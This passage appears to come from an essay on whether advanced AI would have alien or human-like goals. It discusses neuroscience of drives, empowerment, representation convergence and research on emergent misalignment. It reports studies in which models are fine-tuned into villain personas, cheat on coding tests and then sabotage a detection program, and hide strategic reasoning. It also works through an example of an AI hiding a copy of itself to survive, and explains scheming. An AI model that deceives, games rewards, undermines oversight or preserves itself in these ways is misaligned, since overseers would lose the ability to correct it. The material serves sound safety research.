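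Byrnes is very confident about the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about the specific social instincts. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, says researchers are far from validating its details.

Research on laughter fits the theory but doesn't test its central claim. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. According to BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter*, people who have laughing seizures often have damage in the hypothalamus, although others have it at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes. According to a Gresham College lecture, the prefrontal cortex judges whether something is funny and the brainstem coordinates the laugh. None of these findings show how the cortex and the brainstem became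 connected.

Songbirds provide better evidence that learned patterns can control rewards. Many songbirds memorise an older tutor's song and then practise it thousands of times, unlike the bird Byrnes imagined, whose brainstem could recognise a good song from birth. Their dopamine neurons, which signal reward, respond according to whether each note is closer to or further from the tutor's song. The genome can't contain that song, so the reward must depend on a memory of it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song without trying to improve it. Fruit flies seem to have many separate training signals, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own part of the fly's main centre for learning.

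### Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching

Cannell's answer to the wiring problem is correlation-guided proxy matching, in which an innate circuit for a crude version of a concept becomes linked to the learned version because the two are often active together. He argues that evolution made this possible by keeping the older, innate parts of the brain and adding a learning system that does much of the same work in more detail.

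Suppose a baby's three-blob detector fires 100 times, 90 times at faces and 10 times at sockets and other things. Her neurons for faces will be active 90 of those times and her neurons for sockets only a few, so the detector becomes linked mainly to faces. She can then use her learned concept of a face to recognize people without mistaking sockets for them.

Byrnes considers Cannell's account "very much on the right track" and disagrees mostly about details of the mechanism. Byrnes's assessors learn to predict a reaction, such as laughing, whereas Cannell's matching connects two versions of the same concept. In both accounts, the crude signal must coincide with the right thing often enough. For example, a duckling that first sees a person instead of its mother may follow the person. A machine with a good copy of a human innate circuit could likewise become attached to the wrong thing if it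 developed among different sights and sounds.

### A few drives or many?

Byrnes and Cannell therefore largely agree about how innate drives could become attached to learned ideas, but they disagree about how many such drives there are. Cannell thinks that two general ones, curiosity and empowerment, do most of the work. Curiosity is a drive to gain information. Empowerment loosely means having many options in the future. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, which introduced the concept, defined it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to what its sensors later detect:

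empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is what the agent does, S is what it later senses, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information that A provides about S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart.

For example, a toddler in a playpen who can reach 4 distinguishable positions has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her father opens the gate and she can reach 32, it rises to 5 bits. A machine that shows her one of a thousand pictures at random when she presses a button adds nothing to her empowerment, because her choice of button doesn't affect which picture she sees. A dead agent has no empowerment, so an agent that valued empowerment would try to stay alive even without an innate fear of death.

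Empowerment is also the basis of Cannell's view that children learn to seek status. A toddler who can't reach the biscuits has more options if her mother will fetch them. Cannell argues that a general drive for control applies equally to the position of her arm and the beliefs in her mother's head, so she tries to influence both.

Byrnes replies that people do many empowering things without knowing why. Someone with a quick temper may gain influence because others learn not to cross him, but he loses his temper because of his personality, not because he has worked out the advantages. Byrnes also doubts that a baby could calculate which actions will give her more options later. He thinks evolution supplied many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, that together tend to keep people empowered. Calling all these drives approximations to empowerment may be correct, but it doesn't explain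 how any of them works.

He also appeals to heritability. If people sought status only because they had learned that it is useful for almost everything, it would be odd for genes to partly explain why some care about it much more than others. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people might inherit a general drive for control that varies in strength, and a stronger drive could make a person care more about status.

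A drive for empowerment alone might not be enough to make a good learner. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which David Abel proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity. Roughly, empowerment is how much an agent's actions affect what it observes, and plasticity is how much its observations affect what it does. A child needs both, so evolution, or an engineer, would have to find some balance between them.

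The clearest exceptions to empowerment are sex and raising children, which can leave people with far fewer options. Kindness is also an exception. A woman who spends her evenings with a dying neighbour will get no future help from him, and might gain more from dinner with her boss. She might be protecting her reputation, but people also do such things when nobody will find out. Cannell thinks the innate machinery for connecting drives to learned concepts is divided roughly equally between sexual attraction and the social instincts that support altruism, and he doesn't claim that empowerment explains such kindness.

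Cannell and Byrnes therefore disagree less about kindness than about landscapes or status. Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about 5 separate innate social reactions, while Byrnes expects around 30. In *Social drives 1*, he estimates that the brain's whole reward function treats dozens of things as good or bad. The circuits for loneliness and mating, and the many training signals in flies, seem to support the longer list. But we can't settle the number by counting circuits, because a single drive for company might produce friendship, homesickness and the pleasure of gossip.

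### What a simpler reward function would leave out

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a machine's steering subsystem by whether general intelligence needs them. A machine probably needs curiosity, at least early in training. It may also need a drive to pay attention to people or language, since curiosity alone might leave it finding patterns in clouds forever. He thinks social instincts are unnecessary. He mentions sociopaths, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman with no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions. Their social drives differ greatly, but they all have general intelligence.

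Byrnes expects developers to use rewards that no animal has ever had, such as one for increasing a bank balance, because such rewards are easy to write and work well at first. A more capable machine might then find that hacking the bank raises the balance faster. He also expects developers to leave out the drives behind human kindness, because nobody knows how to write them and a machine can be very capable without them.

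Jeff Hawkins, who popularised the idea of cortical uniformity, is less worried. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a copy of the cortex alone would have no goals, just as a map has none. Byrnes agrees, but points out that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A useful machine will also need some source of reward, and we can't infer which rewards developers will choose from the safety of the cortex alone.

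If Cannell is right that there are only a few drives, a machine with curiosity and empowerment might acquire a large part of human motivation. It would probably want knowledge, resources, allies and a good reputation. But these are mostly the desires of an ambitious person, and without social instincts the machine might value its allies only while they were useful. This is why Cannell wants to give machines something like those instincts, or make them seek to empower humans instead of themselves. If Byrnes is right that there are several dozen drives, developers have more to reproduce, and a mistake in any one of them could matter. On either view, a machine that learned only from simple rewards would be unlikely to become kind.

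Copying every human drive would not be safe either. If compassion and spite share a circuit, a faithful copy would include both, and designers would have to understand the circuit well enough to remove only the spite.

Marblestone thinks neuroscience could help with this. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton described the "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with large amounts of computing power and data beat hand-crafted ones. Marblestone accepts this for network designs and learning rules, but argues that researchers have barely explored the signals that determine what a network learns. He hopes neuroscience will offer a "sweet lesson", that brains contain systems that teach as well as systems that learn, and that we should find the teaching systems and learn from them. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He also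 mentions the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that something like a maternal instinct might lead an AI more powerful than humans to care for them. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding", but thinks this kind of research could turn it into a real, if speculative, programme.

He doesn't promise that this will work, since even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. Whether it applies also depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects large language models to fall short of general intelligence, and developers to turn to a more brain-like design. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough, Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

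## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers can copy a trained AI system, train each copy differently and compare the results. They can't do the equivalent with people, since no one can raise the same child twice with different rewards. Most of the systems studied this way are language models, which learn to predict human writing and are then trained further to be useful assistants. These models have almost no built-in skills, so they count as universal learners and offer some evidence about what such learners' goals depend on.

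Researchers have to infer a model's goals from its choices, its behaviour in unfamiliar situations or its internal activity, and these methods can lead to different conclusions.

### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Pope expects AIs to resemble one another partly because similar training produces similar networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

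The test uses pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A network turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar things usually get similar numbers. For a picture of a beagle, the researchers find the ten pictures with the closest representations in a vision model, and the ten captions with the closest representations to the beagle's caption in a language model. The score is the share of those ten captions that belong to one of the ten pictures, averaged over all the pictures in the test.

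More capable language models agreed better with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large unexplained differences. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that could do more tasks were more alike. Their explanation is that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few.

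Larger networks can look alike for less interesting reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a larger network describes each input with more numbers, which leaves more room for chance resemblances. It also has more layers, the successive stages of its processing, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers has more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and measured how similar the models still seemed. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

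(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything below τ counts as 0. For example, an observed score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.45 becomes 0.09.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the inputs overall, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the neighbour-matching measure, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore seem to match vision models more closely in which inputs they represent as alike, but not in how far apart they place them.

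Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover close neighbours or the whole arrangement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the measures set different standards for agreement, and that the training procedure and objective determine which standards independently trained models reliably meet.

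Even perfect agreement on these measures would be weak evidence of shared goals. A butcher and a vegetarian can both group lamb with mutton and know that the two meats come from sheep, yet disagree about whether to eat them.

Usama and Chang (2026) found in *Convergence Without Understanding* that language models can process a question similarly at first and then diverge. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple statistical test could predict whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 out of 1 before that point and 0.274 after it.

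The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because Usama and Chang used the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. In one of their comparisons, untrained networks with random connections scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. But layers within a model normally have the same width, so width alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The experiment tested reasoning, not goals, but it shows that we can't infer what models will do from how similarly they represent a question.

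### A workspace in a language model

Language models may also resemble us in how they organise their thinking. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens outside awareness, but a small part enters a shared "workspace" that many other processes can use. We can put its contents into words, hold them in mind and reason with them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with these functions in Anthropic's language model Claude.

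They started with the first function, being able to put something into words. For each layer of the model, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the model's final layer, from which the model picks its words, both immediately and later in the text. They then averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

This lets researchers translate the activity in a middle layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce at some point. For example, when they asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but its internal activity contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

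When the researchers suppressed this part of the activity, the model could still write fluently and understand text, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The structure therefore does some of what a workspace does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the two have the same architecture. The brain's workspace relies on feedback loops, for instance, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers in one direction for each word.

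This fits Byrnes's suggestion that there may be few practical ways to achieve general intelligence, since training produced the workspace without anyone designing it. The evidence would be stronger if the model had developed the workspace independently, but it learned from people who presumably have one and often write down their reasoning.

The contents of the workspace depended on further training, so the same kind of structure can evidently serve quite different ends. After developers trained the model to be an assistant, ideas such as empathy and safety appeared while it was still reading a user's message. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing ideas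 like "honest" and "integrity" from its workspace largely undid the improvement.

### Training one model in opposite directions

The argument that a general learner can be given any goal assumes that a learner can keep its abilities when its goals are changed. The most direct test is to take a trained model and train copies of it toward opposite goals. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples.

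In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this apparently accidental change emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on incorrect advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the incorrect answers became misaligned, while copies trained on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car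 advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The same team then ran the experiment with rewards, which comes closer to replacing a learner's reward function. They trained some copies of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a reward for accurate answers and others with a reward for inaccurate ones. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, but rewarding inaccurate answers still produced broad misalignment in many of the subjects they tried. The effect was stronger when they started from a version without safety training, so the model's starting point also mattered.

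Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned copies on 5,400 examples of either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of misaligned answers across the three subjects.

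| Model | Trained on good advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 20.7–26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4–35.0% |

Each copy gave 240 answers, so 0.4% is a single answer. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to turn the same model into either a reliable adviser or one that often gave malicious answers. However, the copies didn't keep all their abilities. In every case, training on harmful advice produced more incoherent answers than training on good advice, up to about 18%. The comparison was also uneven, because the models already behaved well and training on good advice only had to preserve that.

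A study of honesty comes closer to separating what a model knows from what it does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a larger Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers had already found a pattern of internal activity in the original model that corresponded to honesty. Adding this pattern to the fine-tuned model's activity raised its honesty score to between 75% and 79%, higher than the original's. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model still represented honesty as the original did, even though it answered less honestly.

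Fine-tuning can also set a preference to a chosen level. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open model to have two different levels of risk aversion. A risk-averse person, for example, might take £40 for certain over a 50% chance of £100. The researchers accurately estimated both levels from the model's choices among options it had not seen in training. They measured only the choices it made before any reasoning, so it might have chosen differently after reasoning.

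These experiments support the claim that one can change a general learner's dispositions without rebuilding its knowledge. They don't show that all goals would be equally easy to install, since good advice, bad advice and caution with money are all common in human writing, and none of the models acquired a goal as unusual as counting grains of sand.

### Arbitrary goals or human vices?

Flawed code contains no instructions to enslave anyone, so the model's other misaligned behaviour must have come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues looked for the source with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening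 it in the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour.

In their written reasoning, some copies of o3-mini named the character they were playing, a "bad boy persona" or DAN. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character users invented to get chatbots to break their rules.

Vetter and colleagues traced such features to human writing. They searched a million web documents for the passages that activated the features most strongly, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. A feature in Gemma 2 led to declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the features that caused misalignment involved seeking power and treating ethics as an obstacle.

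Greed, cruelty and delusions of grandeur are human vices, and these results suggest that fine-tuning activated characters the models had already learned. Becoming the sort of character who harms people may be easier than learning each bad answer separately, because that single change accounts for all of them. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that such a broad change is the easier solution for the model. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. So little training seems more likely to have restored the usual assistant than to have erased a deeply held goal.

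What the models learned before fine-tuning also affects where the misalignment appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. This supports Pope's view that training data strongly influences what a model becomes, although here the villains in that data were part of the influence.

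However, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written stories about villains did not reliably make the models misaligned. It did when the researchers first had an AI rewrite the same material as questions and answers. This may be because the question-and-answer format trains the model to answer as a villain, or because of the AI's phrasing.

The experiments might also have missed stranger goals. Many of the test questions lend themselves to villainous answers, such as one about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the judges looked for malice or harm. Wang and colleagues' rubric counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent. If a model had answered every question by praising the decimals of pi, the judge would probably have recorded a malfunction rather than an alien goal. Vetter and colleagues likewise selected features whose descriptions suggested,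 for example, manipulation or toxicity. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, but this check used the same definition of misalignment.

Real training also mixes many kinds of data, so experiments on one narrow kind may exaggerate how easily a model's character changes. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes this objection to Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in harmless examples. But the same survey reports that even training on outdated bird names can unexpectedly change a model's apparent identity. Such a change need not involve a bad trait.

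### Do language models have preferences of their own?

A model that plays a villain today and an assistant tomorrow may have no lasting goals at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for more stable preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They drew these from a list of 500 that included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. To turn the choices into a ranking, they used a standard formula for the probability of choosing x over y:

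P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If μ is 1 higher for the parrot than for the alternative and both σs are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot 76% of the time.

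A model's choices can be ranked only if they are consistent. A model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has no favourite drink. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did, and consistency generally improved with capability.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models develop value systems, including some values their developers had not intended. In some cases, models valued themselves above humans. The researchers also found that training a model on the preferences of a citizens' assembly reduced the model's political bias, even in situations the training had not covered. So these preferences, like the models' characters, depend on training.

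But a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices, since rankings based on some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then asked the models to enter competitions for the best essay, translation, grant summary or report on a technical failure. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

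A panel of other AI models compared the entries without being told what was at stake. Entries written for a preferred cause won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries written after an appeal to try hard beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some causes, since entries written for a sponsor that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause.

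This is good evidence that consistent answers to a questionnaire don't prove a model has a goal. It is weaker evidence that the models have no goals, since a human translator might not work harder for an imaginary donation either. Refusing to do one's best for a harmful cause also looks like acting on a value, though developers probably trained the models to avoid such causes.

How researchers ask a question can also affect a model's answer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models ranked films when the question was worded differently. Rankings from similar questions about which film was preferable had correlations of about 0.85. When the researchers asked what to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings fell to about 0.3. This need not count as inconsistency, since a human critic might also love one film and recommend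 another to someone else. Forced choices also hide indifference, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that two actions were equally good or that the choice depended on the circumstances.

### What models learn from rewards

Before research shifted mainly to language models, most evidence about artificial goals came from programs that learned to play games for rewards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

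Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, much like making paperclips and pressing the left-hand lever in the wire-bending machine example.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to pick one up. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use, as if collecting them were itself a goal.

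These agents had learned nothing from people, and their goals, seeking keys or the right-hand side of a screen, were strange by our standards and didn't resemble human vices. But the goals weren't random, because the agents had learned to pursue things that had accompanied reward in their small training environments.

A reward can teach a language model the wrong lesson in a different way, because the model has already learned a great deal about people. Developers often reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, and models sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned.

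Other studies have found wider effects. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of fairly harmless cheating, such as filling writing with the words a grader was counting. One model, GPT-4.1, then wrote about setting up a dictatorship. Vetter and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues as one of those showing that misspecified rewards, or even seemingly harmless ones, can lead to emergent misalignment.

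Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the most informative of these experiments in 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests on which those tricks worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage. When they asked it to work on a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

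The model earned rewards for the same tricks in both versions, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. It probably came from what the cheating meant in each version. In human writing, people who break the rules to win often also lie and cover their tracks, whereas someone who bluffs at poker may be honest away from the table. If that is the explanation, the reward determined what the model did on the tests, but its character came from its knowledge of people. This would support the suggestion that learning from the same human writing could make Byrnes's 1,000 machines more alike, but a small change in how a task was described could matter as much as a change in the reward.

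A model might also learn to have reward itself as a goal. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and found the words "reward" and "bias" in its workspace. This shows that the model was representing how its answers would be scored, but not whether a high score was its final goal or only something it had learned to take into account.

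### Are language models the right kind of learner?

Byrnes thinks we can learn little from language models about the machines that worry him most. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes language models and agents that learn from rewards as "profoundly different algorithm classes", and says we can't extrapolate from one to the other. Language models get most of their abilities from a kind of imitation found nowhere in nature. By learning to predict what an angry boss would write, a language model learns to write it, whereas a woman who predicts that her boss is about to shout doesn't start shouting herself.

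A model can therefore acquire human manners, kind or cruel, without having anything like human drives. A brain-like machine would copy people only if its reward function gave it a reason to. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned board games and video games through rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never begin "fighting for justice". If he is right, a brain-like machine might have neither the assistant's good manners nor the villain's vices, and the agent that ran past the coin would be a better guide to its goals than either of them.

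One reply is that rewards already shape language models. Wang and colleagues changed o3-mini's character using only rewards, and Pope argues that the brain also learns mainly by prediction, with a smaller role for reinforcement. But Wang and colleagues suspect that their rewards worked so easily because they drew on something the model already represented. Byrnes could accept this, since it implies that the model had learned the villainous character through imitation and the rewards only brought it out.

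Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, made a more sweeping objection in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He argued that people fear machines that can plot as humans do, working out in private how to get what they want. He agreed that language models showed no sign of this, and concluded that they were not the kind of system people feared. In his view, studying them to learn about such machines would be like studying gorillas to learn how to win philosophical debates with humans.

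In the comments, one reader called the claim of "nearly no data" overstated. The reader accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots provides little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought careful experiments on models built to have particular flaws could provide much more. The reader also suggested that a language model might become very capable while doing all its serious planning in written words, where people could check it. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by the argument.

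Later findings have weakened one of Ruthenis's premises. Gurnee and colleagues report that strategic ideas such as leverage and manipulation can appear in a model's workspace during safety tests even when they are absent from its answers. This shows that some of a model's strategic thinking can be missing from what it writes, though it is far from a secret plan to seize power. By Ruthenis's reasoning, the more language models can deliberate in private, the more relevant they are to the machines he has in mind.

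The objections also don't affect all the evidence equally. A single general learner that can be trained in opposite directions counts against the claim that general intelligence fixes a learner's goals, whether or not it works like a brain. But language models probably go wrong in such human ways because they learned from human writing, and a machine that learned mainly from rewards might go wrong in ways we would find much harder to recognise.

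## Which goals are likely if many are possible

The dispute over whether a superintelligence would have alien goals is mostly about probability. Many people who doubt that it would accept that it could. In the discussion of his 2015 article, Cannell called the orthogonality thesis "probably mostly true in a theoretical sense", and Goertzel makes a similar concession. Their opponents also make claims about likelihood. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as Barnett and colleagues read it, is a prediction about AIs trained roughly the way companies train them now.

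Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can ask what they intend. If they build it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. If we know neither the designers' intentions nor the person's motives, we can still ask what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal.

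### Would an AI want only what its builders put in?

Jeff Hawkins expects the builders' choices to determine an AI's goals. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that a machine could model the world deeply without caring whether it survived. He said that people want to live because evolution gave them that desire, and that the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring without being clever. A smart car might learn its owner's habits, but he doesn't expect it to decide that it is tired of driving. He worries more about people misusing AI, and about things that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses.

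Hawkins accepts that a complete machine needs goals and safeguards as well as an artificial cortex. His own car already has a safeguard that overrides him and brakes when he is about to hit something. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more detailed design with a cost module, which measures how uncomfortable the machine's situation is. Engineers would set one part of this module permanently, and a second part would learn to predict the first part's future output. LeCun suggests, for example, encouraging empathy by making the machine more comfortable when it perceives joy in people nearby.

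Hawkins is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a love of life with it, but a machine can still have a reason to keep running, since it can't finish a job if someone switches it off. Because of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals are likely to try to survive and acquire resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the term because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have these tendencies without one.

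Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 for every minute in which it keeps a greenhouse at the right temperature. If p is the chance that it survives each minute and γ is the discount factor, its expected total is

1 + γp + (γp)² + … = 1/(1 − γp)

With γ and p both at 0.99, the total is about 50. If the machine could raise p to 0.999, perhaps by hiding a spare copy of its program, the total would be about 91. It would therefore gain a great deal by surviving, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. The same would be true if it had learned to forge its reward signal, as long as future signals still counted toward its total.

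Instrumental convergence doesn't apply to every possible machine. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that it comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead. A machine that cared only about answering the present question truthfully would gain nothing from more computers next month. Byrnes doubts that developers will stop at such machines, because it is hard to get things done without wanting them done, and a less cautious company could build a more ambitious rival. But he also rejects the idea that a powerful AI must care only about future outcomes, since people have other preferences too and still developed science and a global economy.

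Builders also have to specify the goals they give a machine. LeCun's example of a machine that is comfortable when people look joyful shows how hard this could be, since the machine might make people happy or might drug them. Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between a clever solution nobody had thought of and a loophole in the instructions, so a machine built to find such solutions will also find loopholes.

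Developers currently deal with loopholes by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and then to fail suddenly. A good enough planner would treat intervention by the developers as another obstacle to plan around, and might behave well until they could no longer stop it. Hawkins could still say that the developers had chosen its goals, but they would have lost the chance to correct a bad choice.

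### Which goals are simple?

Like Bostrom, Cannell thought that simple goals are more likely, but in 2015 he argued that people were wrong about which goals are simple. Making paperclips seems simple only if a programmer can write the goal directly. A universal learner starts with no idea what a paperclip is and has to learn the goal through rewards. Cannell therefore thought it unlikely that anyone would build a dangerous paperclip maker while aiming for something else.

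He was more worried about goals that don't refer to any particular object. His examples were "maximize knowledge" and a proposal by the researcher Alexander Wissner-Gross to maximize future freedom of action, which is close to empowerment. A designer can define either goal in terms of what an agent senses and does, without first teaching it about paperclips or people. Either goal would probably make an agent very dangerous. For example, an agent that maximized only knowledge might replace farmland with laboratories and computers.

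Cannell compared such a machine to a sociopath and thought the film *Ex Machina* illustrated the danger well. In the film, a robot charms a visitor into helping it escape, then leaves him locked in. A machine like this seems a more realistic worry than one that maximizes paperclips, because developers have good reasons to reward curiosity and control in a machine they want to be capable.

He also worried about near misses, such as an AI that cares about too few others, perhaps only its creator, and might behave oddly after the creator died. A reader objected that people's values differ too, so we are all near misses to one another. That is true, but people have roughly similar abilities and usually need one another's cooperation, while a superintelligence might not need anyone's.

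The same reader thought that a machine might need only some human values, and that it would be safer without paranoia, ambition or tribal loyalty. A self-driving car, for example, should take its passengers where they ask to go, not where it guesses they would like to be. Cannell agreed that specialised machines probably don't need altruism, but he thought it mattered more for the general agents that would manage them.

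A goal's simplicity also depends on what the machine has already learned. If a trained model has a million concepts, picking out one takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), whether the concept is "paperclip" or "kindness". Cannell's argument therefore applies best to rewards that designers choose before training. It is weaker for a model that first learns about the world from human writing and acquires its goals later, although human welfare may be too complicated to be a single concept.

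### Counting the possible goals

Another argument for alien goals is that there are so many of them. If only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and we have no reason to think that training favours those, a superintelligence will probably have one of the others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed a version of this argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can later pursue goals of their own. In this version, most of the possible goals that would lead an AI to earn high rewards would make it a schemer. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn those rewards, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it achieve that goal later.

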